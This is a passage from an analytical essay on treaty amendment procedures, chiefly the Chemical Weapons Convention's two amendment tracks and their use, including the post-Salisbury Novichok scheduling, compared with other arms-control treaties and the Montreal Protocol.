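The veto came from another part of the bargain, with states that had wanted to make certain articles impossible to amend. It was essential to getting their agreement, and it gave them more protection than they had asked for because it covers every article.

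### What a state gains by abstaining

The procedure gives a state different powers depending on what it does at the Amendment Conference.

| Choice | Can it stop the amendment at the conference? | Can it stop it later? | Is it bound if the amendment takes effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes no | Yes | No need | Not applicable |
| Votes yes | No | Yes, by not ratifying | Yes |
| Abstains | No | No | Yes |
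| Stays away | No | No | Yes |

To block an amendment outright, a government has to attend and vote no in public. But a government that wants to avoid blame can vote yes and then leave the amendment with its parliament indefinitely, because Article XV sets no deadline for ratification. A large majority in favour would therefore be poor evidence that the amendment would take effect.

A government that supports an amendment but has a slow parliament may help more by abstaining. Once 97 states have voted yes, each further yes vote only adds another required ratification. If each state that votes yes independently has a 98% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them do is about 14% with 97 yes votes (0.98⁹⁷) and 2% with 193 (0.98¹⁹³). At 99.9% the figures are 91% and 82%. As with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states' decisions are not really independent, but extra yes votes still lower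 the chance that every state ratifies. A shrewd sponsor would seek yes votes from 97 governments with quick and reliable parliaments and ask the others to abstain. Even then, each of those 97 states could block the amendment after the vote, and they are about three times as many as have a veto under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Abstaining could also let an amendment bind the United States without the Senate's consent. When the U.S. Senate (1997) approved the treaty, it therefore required an American representative to attend every Amendment Conference and vote yes or no on every proposal, and it required the President to submit any adopted amendment for its approval. So the United States has to either veto an amendment or vote for it, in which case the amendment can't take effect until two thirds of the Senate approves. Any legislature that wants to protect its powers has reason to impose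 the same condition, and each one that does makes the plan of 97 votes harder to carry out.

During the Senate's debate, some senators wanted to let the President ratify only if the other parties agreed to delete Article X, on assistance against chemical attack, and to amend Article XI, on trade. Opponents pointed out that a single party could veto such changes, so the condition would have kept the United States out of the treaty. The Senate removed the condition. No Amendment Conference appears to have met since the treaty entered into force in 1997.

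The rule is defensible because an amendment binds every party, and a state that rejects the new duties can avoid them only by voting no or leaving the treaty. This protection may have made governments more willing to join. But it also makes the main text much harder to amend, which the drafters could accept only because they had arranged an easier procedure for most of the annexes.

### Technical changes: a clock and a presumption of consent

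Paragraphs 4 and 5 of Article XV let the parties change much of the annexes without ratification. Any party may propose a technical change. The Director-General must then evaluate all the change's possible consequences for the treaty, and the Executive Council recommends adoption or rejection. The Council needs two thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41, to decide a matter of substance.

If the Council recommends adoption, the change is approved unless a party objects within 90 days. Under this silence procedure, a state that neglects to respond is treated as consenting, whereas the same kind of neglect has held up the enlargement of the IAEA's Board. Parties must acknowledge the recommendation within ten days of receiving it, which makes it less likely that a state is silent because the recommendation never arrived.

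The table shows the latest date for each step if nobody objects.

| Step | Time limit | Day |
|---|---|---|
| The Director-General receives the proposal | | 0 |
| The Director-General evaluates it | 60 days from receipt | 60 |
| The Executive Council makes its recommendation | 90 days from receipt | 90 |
| The period for objections ends | 90 days from the recommendation | 180 |
| The change enters into force for all parties | 180 days from notice of its approval | 360 |

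The first two limits overlap, because both run from the day the proposal arrives. If the Director-General takes the full 60 days, the Council has only 30 left to use the evaluation. For the first proposal to add nerve agents to Schedule 1, the evaluation came on day 59 and the recommendation on day 90, according to the documents in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023).

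An undisputed change therefore takes about a year, plus a few days for mail. It could take less time if the Council makes its recommendation before day 90. The waits for objections and for entry into force normally total 270 days, but the Council can recommend a period other than 180 days for the second. The second wait gives governments time to change their laws and companies time to prepare declarations.

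Any party can interrupt the process by objecting. Article XV does not require the party to give reasons, and the decisions in the Canada Treaty Series record only that "a State Party objected", without naming it. An objection sends the proposal to the next session of the Conference, which decides it as a matter of substance. The Conference must first seek consensus. If there is none, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours to allow more negotiation, after which two thirds of those present and voting can adopt the change.

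If all 193 parties vote, adoption takes 129 votes and 65 opponents can prevent it. Abstentions do not count, so adoption usually takes fewer votes. The Conference needs only a majority of the parties, 97, to meet, so 65 votes could in principle bind all 193. If a party objects on the last permitted day, the wait for the Conference might add most of a year, and a disputed change could take about two years.

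The procedure is the same when the Council recommends rejection. The proposal fails if no state objects within 90 days, but a single objection sends it to the Conference, which can still adopt it by a two-thirds vote. One state can therefore delay a change the Council supports or force a Conference decision on one it opposes, but it cannot decide the outcome alone. Article XV has no rule for cases where neither recommendation gets 28 votes in the Council.

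Legislatures have kept some role in this process. The U.S. Senate required the President to tell its Foreign Relations Committee within ten days of learning of any proposal to add a chemical to a schedule. The President must then report on the likely effects on American industry and national security, and consult the Senate on whether to object before the Council acts. The Senate cannot block a change, but opponents of the change have time to press the administration to object. Many states will also need new national laws or regulations to apply a change that already binds them internationally.

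### Why the drafters separated the tracks

The negotiators had spent years on detailed inspection rules for an industry that no international body had inspected in this way before. According to the chairman's note for the Conference on Disarmament, they increasingly recognized that they could not find rigid solutions to problems that would become clear only in practice. The great majority of delegations wanted a procedure for changing all the annexes without ratification. They argued that the rules were untested and that it would be dangerous to wait for every parliament each time experience showed a mistake.

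A minority replied that inspection rules are substantive because they determine who may enter a factory, what records that person may see and who else will learn what the records contain. Several governments thought their parliaments should decide such matters, and wanted most of the annexes to stay under the ratification procedure.

Both sides had a point, and the compromise, which the committee adopted on 19 June 1992, divides the annexes. The faster track is open to changes "of an administrative or technical nature", but it cannot touch the parts that most affect civil rights. The excluded parts are:

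- Part X of the Verification Annex, which governs challenge inspections. Under these, any party can demand that the OPCW inspect a site in another state that it suspects of a violation, whether or not anyone has declared that site.
- Definitions in Part I of the same annex that relate only to challenge inspections.
- Section A of the Confidentiality Annex, which sets the general principles for handling confidential information.
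- Section C of the same annex, which protects sensitive installations and data during inspections.

The faster procedure also cannot change the articles in the main text, including the ban, the definition of a chemical weapon and Article XV itself. So a two-thirds majority cannot use the faster procedure to expand what that procedure covers.

Challenge inspections show why the minority cared. If an American owner refuses entry, the U.S. Senate requires the government to obtain a criminal search warrant based on probable cause for a challenge inspection, but only an administrative warrant for a routine inspection of a declared site. A change that let inspectors into more places at shorter notice might therefore raise a constitutional question in the United States, even if officials in The Hague considered it procedural.

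The drafters also kept some foreseeable changes out of Article XV. In February 1992 Russia's foreign minister had warned that his country might not be able to destroy its chemical weapons within the planned ten years. The draft kept the deadline but allowed the Executive Council to adjust the intermediate targets and the Conference to grant an extension with conditions. Delegates had also failed to agree on how far to inspect plants that make unlisted chemicals. The draft put off those inspections until the fourth year and let the Conference reconsider in the third. This approach works well for problems negotiators can foresee, because they can agree in advance who will decide and within what limits.

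Negotiators in Geneva used the two-track design again in the nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996. Its Article VII has a full procedure for amending any part of the treaty and, according to an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists, a simplified one for administrative or technical changes to parts of its protocol and annexes. The treaty is not in force, so its parties have not been able to use either procedure.

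### Who decides what is technical

Article XV does not define "administrative or technical". The Executive Council first judges whether a change qualifies when it examines the proposal. If it recommends adoption and nobody objects, that judgement stands. If somebody objects, the Conference decides both whether the change is technical and whether to adopt it, and a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough for each decision.

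Whether a proposal is classified as a technical change or an amendment can matter more than its merits. Suppose several states propose to lower the Schedule 3 declaration threshold from 30 tonnes to 10. They call this a technical adjustment, while states with large chemical industries call it a new duty on hundreds of companies. If the Conference agrees that the change is technical, the proposal can pass over the objections of up to 64 states. Otherwise, the sponsors must use the amendment procedure, where one no vote defeats the proposal.

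A large majority could therefore avoid the veto by calling a substantive change technical, and no independent judge has to approve the label. The safeguards are the size of the required majority and a fixed list of the most sensitive provisions, which no vote on the meaning of "technical" can shorten. Requiring unanimity on the label would have been worse, since any state could then have restored its veto by disputing the classification.

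The schedules are a special case, because Article XV, paragraph 4 of the Chemical Weapons Convention applies the faster procedure to "all changes" to the Annex on Chemicals. This most naturally means that nobody has to show that such a change is technical. When the Conference adopted the first additions in 2019, it still declared that they met paragraph 4's requirements, and so avoided an argument about the wording.

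Politics shaped the schedules from the start, so it is good that they do not depend on the label. In 1992 some delegations wanted botulinum toxin in Schedule 2, partly because the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, but others succeeded in having it removed from the list. The chairman settled another dispute by keeping the precursors of two nitrogen mustards in Schedule 3 and dropping three other chemicals.

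The word "all" also covers the guidelines for choosing which chemicals to list, since they are in the same annex. The parties could loosen those guidelines, or remove sarin from Schedule 1, without any state ratifying the change. Sarin would still be illegal as a weapon, because Article I bans chemical weapons and Article II defines them. But states would no longer have to declare the small amounts they make for research or protection, and inspectors could no longer routinely check that the amounts were small.

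## How the Chemical Weapons Convention's technical changes have worked in practice

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have used the faster procedure in Article XV for three sets of changes. In 1999 they relaxed a rule that was delaying safety tests on shellfish, and in 2005 they relaxed another that was obstructing Libya's plan to convert a weapons plant into a medicine factory. In 2020 they tightened the rules by adding several kinds of nerve agent to Schedule 1, after one of them killed a woman in England. They handled a missed deadline and an ambiguous definition through decisions of the Conference, without using Article XV.

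### Salisbury and the two proposals

On 4 March 2018 somebody used a nerve agent in Salisbury to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. On 30 June two people in nearby Amesbury fell ill from the same chemical, which was in a discarded perfume bottle, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. Britain charged two Russian intelligence officers with the attack, but Russia denied any part in it.

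The chemical was a Novichok, the name for several families of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret during the Cold War. The Convention's ban on weapons covered it, but routine inspections did not because it was not on any of the Convention's schedules.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed on 16 October 2018 that the parties add two Novichok families to Schedule 1. Russia replied on 29 November with a list of its own. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, describe its five groups of chemicals:

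- Two groups were smaller selections from the families that the three countries had proposed.
- One was a single further Novichok agent.
- One consisted of carbamates, which are chemically unrelated to Novichoks but attack the same enzyme in the nervous system. The United States had studied them as weapons during the Cold War but never produced any.
- One was a group of chemicals that some publications had described, perhaps wrongly, as Novichoks.

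The Executive Council recommended the three-country proposal by consensus on 14 January 2019, although Russia reportedly dissociated itself from the decision. On 25 February the Council declined to adopt Russia's own proposal, which listed five groups of chemicals. The OPCW's secretariat had found that four of the groups met the guidelines for Schedule 1 but that the fifth might not. Sanders-Zakre (2019), in *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List*, quotes a Canadian diplomat as saying that Russia refused to remove the fifth group. The Russian embassy in The Hague blamed "politicized causes" for the Council's decision.

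### Two objections and a bargain

A technical change goes to the Conference if even one state party objects within 90 days. On 9 April 2019, five days before the deadline, Russia objected to the Council's recommendation on the three-country proposal. Burundi objected the same day to the outcome on Russia's own proposal, according to the CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a set of daily reports for a network of non-governmental organisations. The timing suggests that the two governments had coordinated.

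Burundi's objection may have filled a gap in Article XV, which has no rule for a proposal that the Council neither recommends nor rejects. In the Conference's later decision, reprinted in the Canada Treaty Series, the parties wrote that the Council had examined the Russian proposals, that the secretariat had sent everyone a note about the outcome, and that a state had objected to its contents. They did not write that the Council had recommended rejection. These steps were apparently enough to put the proposal before the Conference.

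Russia suggested on 30 April that the four governments merge the two proposals. The three sponsors refused and insisted that the Conference decide on each separately, but they held talks with Russia and the secretariat over the summer. Costanzi and Koblentz write that Russia realised other states would not support its last group of chemicals. It dropped the group in September, and the United States and Britain welcomed the change.

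The Conference took up both proposals on 27 November 2019. Nobody asked to speak, and the chairman adopted them together with one strike of the gavel. The CWC Coalition's *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019) records that the adoption took a few seconds and that delegates applauded.

| Date | Step | Days since the first proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands make their proposal | 0 |
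| 29 November 2018 | Russia makes its proposal | 44 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Council recommends the three-country proposal | 90 |
| 25 February 2019 | The Council declines to adopt the Russian proposal | 132 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia and Burundi object | 175 |
| 24 September 2019 | The secretariat circulates Russia's shorter list | 343 |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts both proposals | 407 |
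| 10 December 2019 | The Director-General notifies the parties | 420 |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes bind all parties | 600 |

If Russia had not objected, the three-country proposal could have taken effect on about day 360, in October 2019. The objection delayed it by about eight months, most of which the parties spent waiting for the Conference's annual session.

Russia could delay the proposal but not defeat it alone, because a two-thirds majority could adopt it and the sponsors probably had the votes. Russia would then have lost in public over the agent used in Salisbury, and its own list would probably have failed too. Instead, it dropped one group from its list and got the other four onto the schedule, including chemicals that the United States had once studied. The sponsors got their proposal through unchanged and gave up little by accepting the shorter Russian list, since the secretariat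 had already found those chemicals eligible.

It also helped that neither decision assigned blame. The text on the three-country proposal mentions the poisonings in Salisbury and Amesbury but names no culprit, so Russia could support it while still denying that it had ever researched Novichoks, though this denial was hard to reconcile with its own proposal to list some of them.

The consensus is more surprising given the disputes at the OPCW at the time. In June 2018 a special session had voted, over strong opposition, to let the organisation identify who had used chemical weapons. The review conference that November ended without an agreed report. At the 2019 session that adopted the new entries, Russia and China objected to the budget, which included money for identifying attackers, and the United States called for a roll-call vote. The parties could still agree on the list of chemicals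 because changing it did not reopen that dispute.

### What the parties added and what they left out

The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) has four new entries. Two cover large families of Novichok agents, one covers the single agent from the Russian list, and one covers two families of carbamates.

A schedule entry that names a single chemical may not cover a slight variation of it. An entry for a family of chemicals is much harder to evade because it describes a general structure and a range of variations, so it normally still covers a slightly different version of a listed agent.

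Costanzi and Koblentz therefore urged the parties to list the whole family to which the single Novichok agent belongs. They also wanted the schedule to include another Novichok family already known from published accounts, and other carbamates, some allegedly as potent as the nerve agent VX. The Conference did not add any precursors, the ingredients for making the new agents. The Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate export controls, later added some of these to its own list.

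The parties drew up the new schedule entries after an earlier poisoning, but these left out some families of Novichoks. In August 2020, less than three months after the changes took effect, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned, apparently with a Novichok from one of those families.

Schedule 1 duties do not apply to research and medical laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year in total. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, facilities that a state has already dismantled are also exempt. They point to Shikhany, the Soviet research centre where, according to former weapons scientists, chemists first developed Novichoks in the 1970s. Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the centre. If it finished before June 2020, it would never have to declare the site under the new rules. The long wait before a change takes effect therefore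 also gives a government time to dismantle facilities it does not want to declare.

The entries can do little about a state that denies having the agents, because it declares nothing and routine inspectors go only to declared sites. Other parties can request a challenge inspection, but none is known to have done so, even after Salisbury.

The changes bound every party in June 2020 without any further act of consent, although national law sometimes took longer to change. The Canada Treaty Series lists them as entering into force for Canada, one of the sponsors, on 5 February 2021, eight months after they took effect internationally. This is probably the date of a domestic step.

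### Why the schedules went 22 years without a change

The Convention entered into force in April 1997, and its parties first agreed to change a schedule in November 2019. Western governments knew about the Novichok programme by the 1990s. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, they did not ask for the agents to be listed during the original negotiations because they feared that a listing would expose their intelligence sources and methods, and that publicising a new class of nerve agents would help others to make them.

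These reasons explain the omission in 1993 well, but they became much weaker later. In 2009, according to Costanzi and Koblentz, the Soviet chemist Vil Mirzayanov published the structures of the agents in a memoir. Governments could no longer keep the structures secret, but they could still avoid confirming them. An official listing would have been evidence to anyone who wanted to make the agents that the structures in the book were real. Even after Salisbury, scientists disagreed about how poisonous the agents were, and computer studies did not support the extreme figures that Mirzayanov had reported. A government that wanted to preserve such doubts had a reason to say nothing about the agents.

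Governments also had little to gain by making a proposal. A listing would only have added inspection duties, and no state admitted to having anything to inspect. The sponsor would have had to accuse Russia, at least implicitly, and would have invited a counter-proposal. When three governments made a proposal in 2018, Russia followed 44 days later with its own list, which included American research.

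The poisonings changed most of this. OPCW experts had confirmed the identity of the chemical by April 2018, so naming its family revealed much less. A death also made it harder for governments to do nothing and for anyone to oppose a listing. The structures had been in print for nine years without any state acting on them, so the attack best explains the timing of the change.

Under Article XV only a state party can propose a change, so scientists could not have started the process without a government. In May 2018 the Director-General asked the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent experts, to collect published information on new nerve agents. The board reportedly found no peaceful use for Novichoks. It could have been asked the same question years earlier, but it could not have proposed the change itself. The time limits and the presumption of consent shorten the process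 only after a government decides that a proposal is worth making.

### Saxitoxin: a rule that delayed shellfish tests

The 2019 decisions were the first changes to the schedules, as Director-General Fernando Arias observed in the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* (2019). The OPCW's edition of the Convention lists two earlier changes under Article XV, both to the Verification Annex, so Costanzi and Koblentz are wrong to call the 2019 decisions the first modification of the treaty.

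The earlier of these concerned saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 poison from marine algae. It builds up in shellfish and can kill people who eat them. Laboratories need tiny amounts of it because the standard test for contaminated shellfish uses a pure sample for comparison. More than thirty countries were running such tests in 1998.

The Verification Annex required the sending and receiving governments to notify the OPCW at least 30 days before any Schedule 1 chemical crossed a border. Laboratories that had once received saxitoxin within days now waited up to six or eight weeks. Nobody could predict when a toxic algal bloom would appear or how long shellfish would stay poisonous afterwards, so a laboratory without a saxitoxin sample might be unable to test shellfish when it needed to.

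Experts met in The Hague in September 1998 to discuss the problem. The OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998) reproduces a statement by thirteen of them that the notice period "puts at risk human lives" and that shipments of less than 5 milligrams would meet urgent needs in research and health. One supplier sent saxitoxin in units of 360 micrograms, so 5 milligrams is almost fourteen units.

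The change took effect on 31 October 1999. It exempts shipments of 5 milligrams or less from the 30-day rule, but only for medical or diagnostic purposes, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade's *Change to Section B of Part VI of The Annex*. The sender can instead notify the OPCW at the time of the transfer. The scientists had wanted a broader exemption. Some of them needed a radioactively labelled form of saxitoxin for research, including work on an antidote, and suppliers had almost stopped shipping it.

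The drafters had applied a rule meant for nerve agents to a substance that food inspectors used every day, and the parties corrected this two and a half years after the Convention entered into force. Finland timed its new national law to take effect on the same day as the correction. The OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000) shows that several other states were still changing their laws in January 2000, more than two months after the correction took effect.

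### Libya's factory and an expired deadline

The next problem was a deadline that had passed before Libya joined the Convention. The Convention requires states to destroy their chemical weapons factories, but in exceptional cases the Conference can let them convert a factory to peaceful use. All conversions had to be complete by 29 April 2003, six years after the Convention entered into force. Libya became a party on 5 February 2004 and wanted to convert its plant at Rabta to make cheap vaccines and medicines against HIV/AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis.

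Libya proposed a technical change with the support of 17 other states, and the United States backed it too. The Executive Council recommended it on 14 October 2004. Another 27 states had not yet joined the convention, and some of them might have old weapons plants. According to OPCW (2004), the Council also wanted to give these states an incentive to join.

The new paragraph, which OPCW (2005) prints in full, gives any state that joins late up to six years from its own entry into the treaty to complete a conversion. The Conference must still approve each request, and inspectors watch the conversion and then monitor the plant for ten years. The Director-General announced in January 2005 that the change was in force, only about three months after the Council recommended it. This timing suggests that no state objected and that the Council had shortened the usual 180-day wait.

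The changes for saxitoxin and for Libya both relaxed the rules, and in each case somebody could show exactly what harm the old rule did. A sponsor can limit the risk of relaxing a rule by attaching conditions, as both changes did. The saxitoxin change has a weight limit and a list of permitted purposes, and the Libya change keeps the factory under inspection for a decade. Without such conditions, a state could use a silence procedure to loosen a rule for its own benefit while other governments were not paying attention.

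### The destruction deadline of 2012

The Convention gave states that owned chemical weapons ten years to destroy them, until April 2007, and allowed the Conference to extend the deadline by up to five years. By 2011 it was clear that the United States and Russia, which had by far the largest stockpiles, would miss the extended deadline of 29 April 2012, as would Libya.

On 1 December 2011, instead of moving the deadline again, the Conference adopted a decision on what would happen to states that missed it. The OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) shows how the arrangement worked ten years later. The United States, by then the only state with declared weapons left, had set itself a completion date of September 2023. Every year it reported to the Conference on its progress and on what it was doing about delays. The Director-General reported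 separately, using information from OPCW inspectors, and the Conference reviewed the reports at a special meeting.

A technical change like the one that moved a deadline for Libya in 2005 would have been much harder to defend here, because the basic ten-year limit is in Article IV of the main text, where any party can veto a change. An extension would also have excused the two largest possessors from a central duty shortly before they broke it.

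By leaving the deadline alone, the Conference kept the late states in breach and made them account for it in annual reports. Iran, whose people suffered heavily from Iraqi chemical attacks in the 1980s, could raise the matter at each session and did so in 2019 and 2021. The United States destroyed its last declared weapon in July 2023, eleven years after the deadline but two months before the date it had set itself. This completed the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that states had declared (Costanzi 2023, *The Chemical Weapons Convention Is Stronger Than You Think*). Nobody can show that the annual reports sped up the destruction, since the plan to finish in 2023 dates from 2012.

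The weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War had the same 2012 deadline, and the parties made a similar arrangement for them. The Executive Council approved a new plan in February 2012 and another in 2017, after progress was slower than expected. Work was still going on in 2021, when the Conference urged Japan to finish as soon as possible.

### The 2021 vote on law enforcement

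The Convention allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement but does not define law enforcement. According to the CWC Coalition's reports, the negotiators left such ambiguities in deliberately because they needed them to reach consensus on the whole text. In October 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol that acts on the central nervous system, killing more than a hundred hostages. Governments disagreed about whether the Convention permitted this.

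Australia, Switzerland and the United States spent years preparing a decision that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Article II lists the permitted purposes, so changing the list would have required an amendment, which any opponent could have vetoed. The sponsors instead asked the Conference to adopt an understanding of the existing text, which required the support of two thirds of those voting.

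The Conference adopted the decision on 1 December 2021 by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. Russia led the opposition, and its main legal objection was that the decision took away something the Convention permitted, which only an amendment could do. The objection has some merit. If states agreed to an ambiguous term because they could not agree on a clear one, choosing one meaning by a later vote gives some of them a treaty they did not accept. The 85 votes were also fewer than the 97, a majority of all parties, that an amendment would have required.

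Supporters could answer that the decision only applied the text. The Convention permits a toxic chemical only if its type and quantity are consistent with a permitted purpose. Nobody can control the dose each person receives when an aerosol spreads through a room of people of different ages and health. The OPCW's scientific advisers reported in 2003 that a compound with a sufficient margin of safety was unlikely to exist. On that evidence, using such an aerosol is not consistent with the purpose of law enforcement, however that term is defined.

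This reading of Article II is persuasive, but the parties did not all agree to it. Under the International Law Commission's conclusions, a later agreement counts in interpreting a treaty because the parties share it, and ten parties said they did not share this one. A government that voted against the decision can still claim that its police may use these chemicals. The Conference's formal decision makes that claim harder to defend, but not everyone accepts that it is a legal bar.

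The June 2018 vote on identifying attackers had led to similar problems. The majority got the new investigators it wanted, but the disagreement spread to the budget, which the parties had to put to a vote in 2018 and again in 2019. Pakistan complained that the decision had upset the balance between the secretariat and the governments that oversee it.

### Since 2020

The parties have not changed the schedules since June 2020, and no government appears to have publicly proposed a change between 2024 and October 2026. The gaps that Costanzi and Koblentz identified therefore remain. Getting enough votes should not be the main obstacle to closing them. The OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) lists 157 participating states, and if all of them had voted, 105 could have adopted a new entry even if the rest objected. The next annual session is due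 in November 2026.

New chemicals may also start to appear faster. The scientific advisers warned in 2008 that faster drug discovery was yielding many compounds that act very selectively on the central nervous system, and that some had obvious uses as weapons. AI systems that propose new molecules could speed up the same search. The OPCW has run an Artificial Intelligence Research Challenge, but such research does not itself add chemicals to the Convention's schedules.

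A family entry covers variations on a known agent. It would not cover an entirely new class of poison that an AI system helped to design, although the convention's ban on chemical weapons would. A state that wanted inspectors to look for such a poison would have to choose between keeping the chemical secret and adding it to the schedule, which would reveal it to everyone. Western governments faced the same choice over Novichoks in the 1990s.

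## Which designs allowed updating and which froze

The main treaties covered so far contain nine procedures for changing their rules. Five have produced at least one change that took effect, and the other four have produced none.

| Procedure | Veto holders | Votes needed | National ratification | Binds dissenters | Changes in force | Time taken | Route used when blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
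| UN Charter, Article 108 | 5 | Two thirds of members | Two thirds, including all five | Yes | Three, the last in 1973 | 20 to 30 months | Practice on abstentions; peacekeeping |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, Article II | 3 | Majority of parties | Majority, including all three | Yes | None | Conference met 22 months after enough states asked | New treaty of 1996; moratoria |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Article VIII | About 33 | Majority of parties | Majority, including all veto holders | No | None | Not applicable | Review conferences; inspection protocols; separate treaties |
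| NPT, Article X(2), on duration | None | Majority of parties | No | Yes | Indefinite extension, 1995 | Under four weeks | Not blocked |
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | None | Two thirds of those voting | Two thirds of members | Yes | Three; two more pending since 1999 | Under two years to more than five | Board decisions; voluntary protocols |
| Physical protection convention | None | Two thirds of parties | Two thirds of parties | No | One | Nearly 11 years | Summit pledges; a Security Council resolution |
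| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), Article XI | None | No voting rule | Majority of parties | No | None | Not applicable | Declarations by review conferences |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), main text | All 193 | Majority of parties, none against | Every state that voted yes | Yes | None | Not applicable | Conference decisions |
| CWC, technical changes | None | No objection, or two thirds of those voting | No | Yes | Three sets | 600 days for the nerve agents | Disputes go to the Conference |

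### The number of vetoes

Vetoes are a good explanation for why the NPT has never been amended, because a sponsor has little reason to propose an amendment that each of some 33 governments must ratify. They also explain why the main text of the CWC has never been amended, since any party can vote an amendment down.

The other cases fit less well. The UN Charter has more veto holders than the test-ban treaty, but its members have amended it three times, while the test-ban treaty's parties have never amended theirs. No state can veto an amendment to the BWC, yet its parties have never amended it either.

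The most useful comparison is between the 1963 amendment to the UN Charter and the 1999 amendment to the IAEA Statute. Both add seats to a governing body, need ratification by two thirds of the members and bind every member. The Charter amendment took effect in 623 days, even though five states could have vetoed it. No state can veto the IAEA amendment, but after 27 years it has only 70 of the 120 acceptances it needs.

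The IAEA's members attached an awkward condition to the amendment, a list that assigns every state to a region. But the list does not stop any state from accepting it. To win acceptances, the IAEA says, its Director General raises the amendment in bilateral meetings and its lawyers help governments with legislation. Even so, the Dutch Treaty Database lists only six acceptances since August 2023. At that rate the remaining 50 would take more than twenty years, and longer if the Agency keeps admitting members.

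### Ratification

The need for national ratification explains more of the record, mainly because it accounts for delays that nobody wanted. UN members took thirty months to change "seven" to "nine" in Article 109 of the Charter. IAEA members have yet to bring into force a 1999 amendment allowing two-year budgets. Parties acted faster when they didn't need ratification. NPT parties made the treaty permanent in under four weeks, and CWC parties gave Libya a new deadline about three months after the Executive Council recommended it.

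The 1963 amendments to the UN Charter, which needed ratification, took 623 days, and the Novichok entries in the CWC's Schedule 1, which did not, took 600. These figures don't show that ratification adds little delay, because they measure different periods. The Charter figure runs from adoption to entry into force, so it leaves out seven years of argument before the vote. The Novichok figure runs from the first proposal, so it includes the whole dispute with Russia.

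| | First proposal to entry into force | Adoption to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Charter enlargement | About nine years | 623 days |
| Novichok entries | 600 days | 193 days |

The CWC fixes 180 of the 193 days in advance as a waiting period. Nobody could have predicted the 623 days, because they depended on when the last permanent member ratified.

Ratification cannot fully explain why some treaties froze. The test-ban amendment failed before it reached any parliament. The Charter amendments were ratified by 95 states in under two years, so governments can act quickly when they want an amendment.

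### What a change takes away

The Charter amendments did not change the permanent seats or the veto, and the new entries in Schedule 1 did not ban any weapon that was lawful before. By contrast, the test-ban amendment would have ended underground testing by two of the three governments whose consent it needed. No veto holder in the table has ratified an amendment that took away its veto or a weapon, although the permanent members did accept a smaller share of Security Council seats.

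The content of a change therefore predicts quite well whether a veto holder will block it, but not whether anyone will make the effort to get it through. Deleting the UN Charter's enemy-state clauses would disadvantage no government, yet they remain. Adding "use" to the BWC's prohibitions would have taken no lawful option from any party that had given up its right to retaliate, but the parties preferred a declaration.

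The Soviet Union and France voted against the 1963 enlargement, so calling it harmless may be hindsight. If "harmless" only means that the veto holders eventually ratified it, the label doesn't explain why they did.

These explanations work better together. A veto holder can block a change that would hurt it. Even a change that would hurt nobody can fail for lack of ratifications if too few governments stand to gain from it.

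Nine procedures are too few to prove even this. Four of the five without a veto have produced a change, compared with one of the four with a veto. If the five successes had fallen at random among the nine procedures, a split at least this favourable to the veto explanation would occur about 17% of the time. Both procedures that don't require ratification have produced a change, as have three of the seven that do, and the equivalent figure for that split is about 28%. This crude count slightly favours the veto explanation because it ignores how long the changes took and why the other procedures failed, where ratification matters most.

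Even these percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. The cases are not independent, because the drafters of the NPT copied much of its amendment clause from the test-ban treaty, and the same few powers shaped most of the others. The treaties also differ in age, membership and subject, so there are more possible explanations than cases.

### Whether low stakes explain the easy procedures

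Perhaps the easy procedures did not make the rules flexible. Governments know what they are signing, so they may allow a simple procedure only for matters they care little about. If so, those matters change easily because the stakes are low.

The drafting of the CWC supports this suspicion. Its negotiators excluded the most sensitive parts of the annexes, above all challenge inspections, from the faster procedure. In *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, Helfer (2007) found the same pattern in environmental treaties, where states must consent to the basic obligations and other parties can impose only finer adjustments. He also cites the International Monetary Fund, where some important amendments bind every member once three fifths of the members, with 85% of the votes, approve them. The United States can veto these amendments because it has more than 15% of the votes.

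But low stakes cannot be the whole explanation, because even trivial changes often stall under hard procedures. Deleting the UN Charter's enemy-state clauses and moving the IAEA to two-year budgets are about as trivial as treaty changes get, and both have been stuck for decades. In these cases the procedure itself seems to be the obstacle.

An easy procedure for an important decision would be a stronger test. The 1995 decision on the NPT's duration is one example, since a simple majority could settle the whole treaty's future. But the parties used that power only once, and they avoided a vote. The ozone treaty has a longer record.

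### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol*, the parties can "adjust" the limits on chemicals the treaty already controls:

1. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The parties make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment as a last resort. According to Helfer, it must include a majority of the industrialized countries and a majority of the developing countries that vote.
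3. The decision binds all parties. It takes effect six months after the depositary notifies them, unless the parties choose another date, as the text in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* provides.

No parliament has to ratify an adjustment, and no party can opt out of one.

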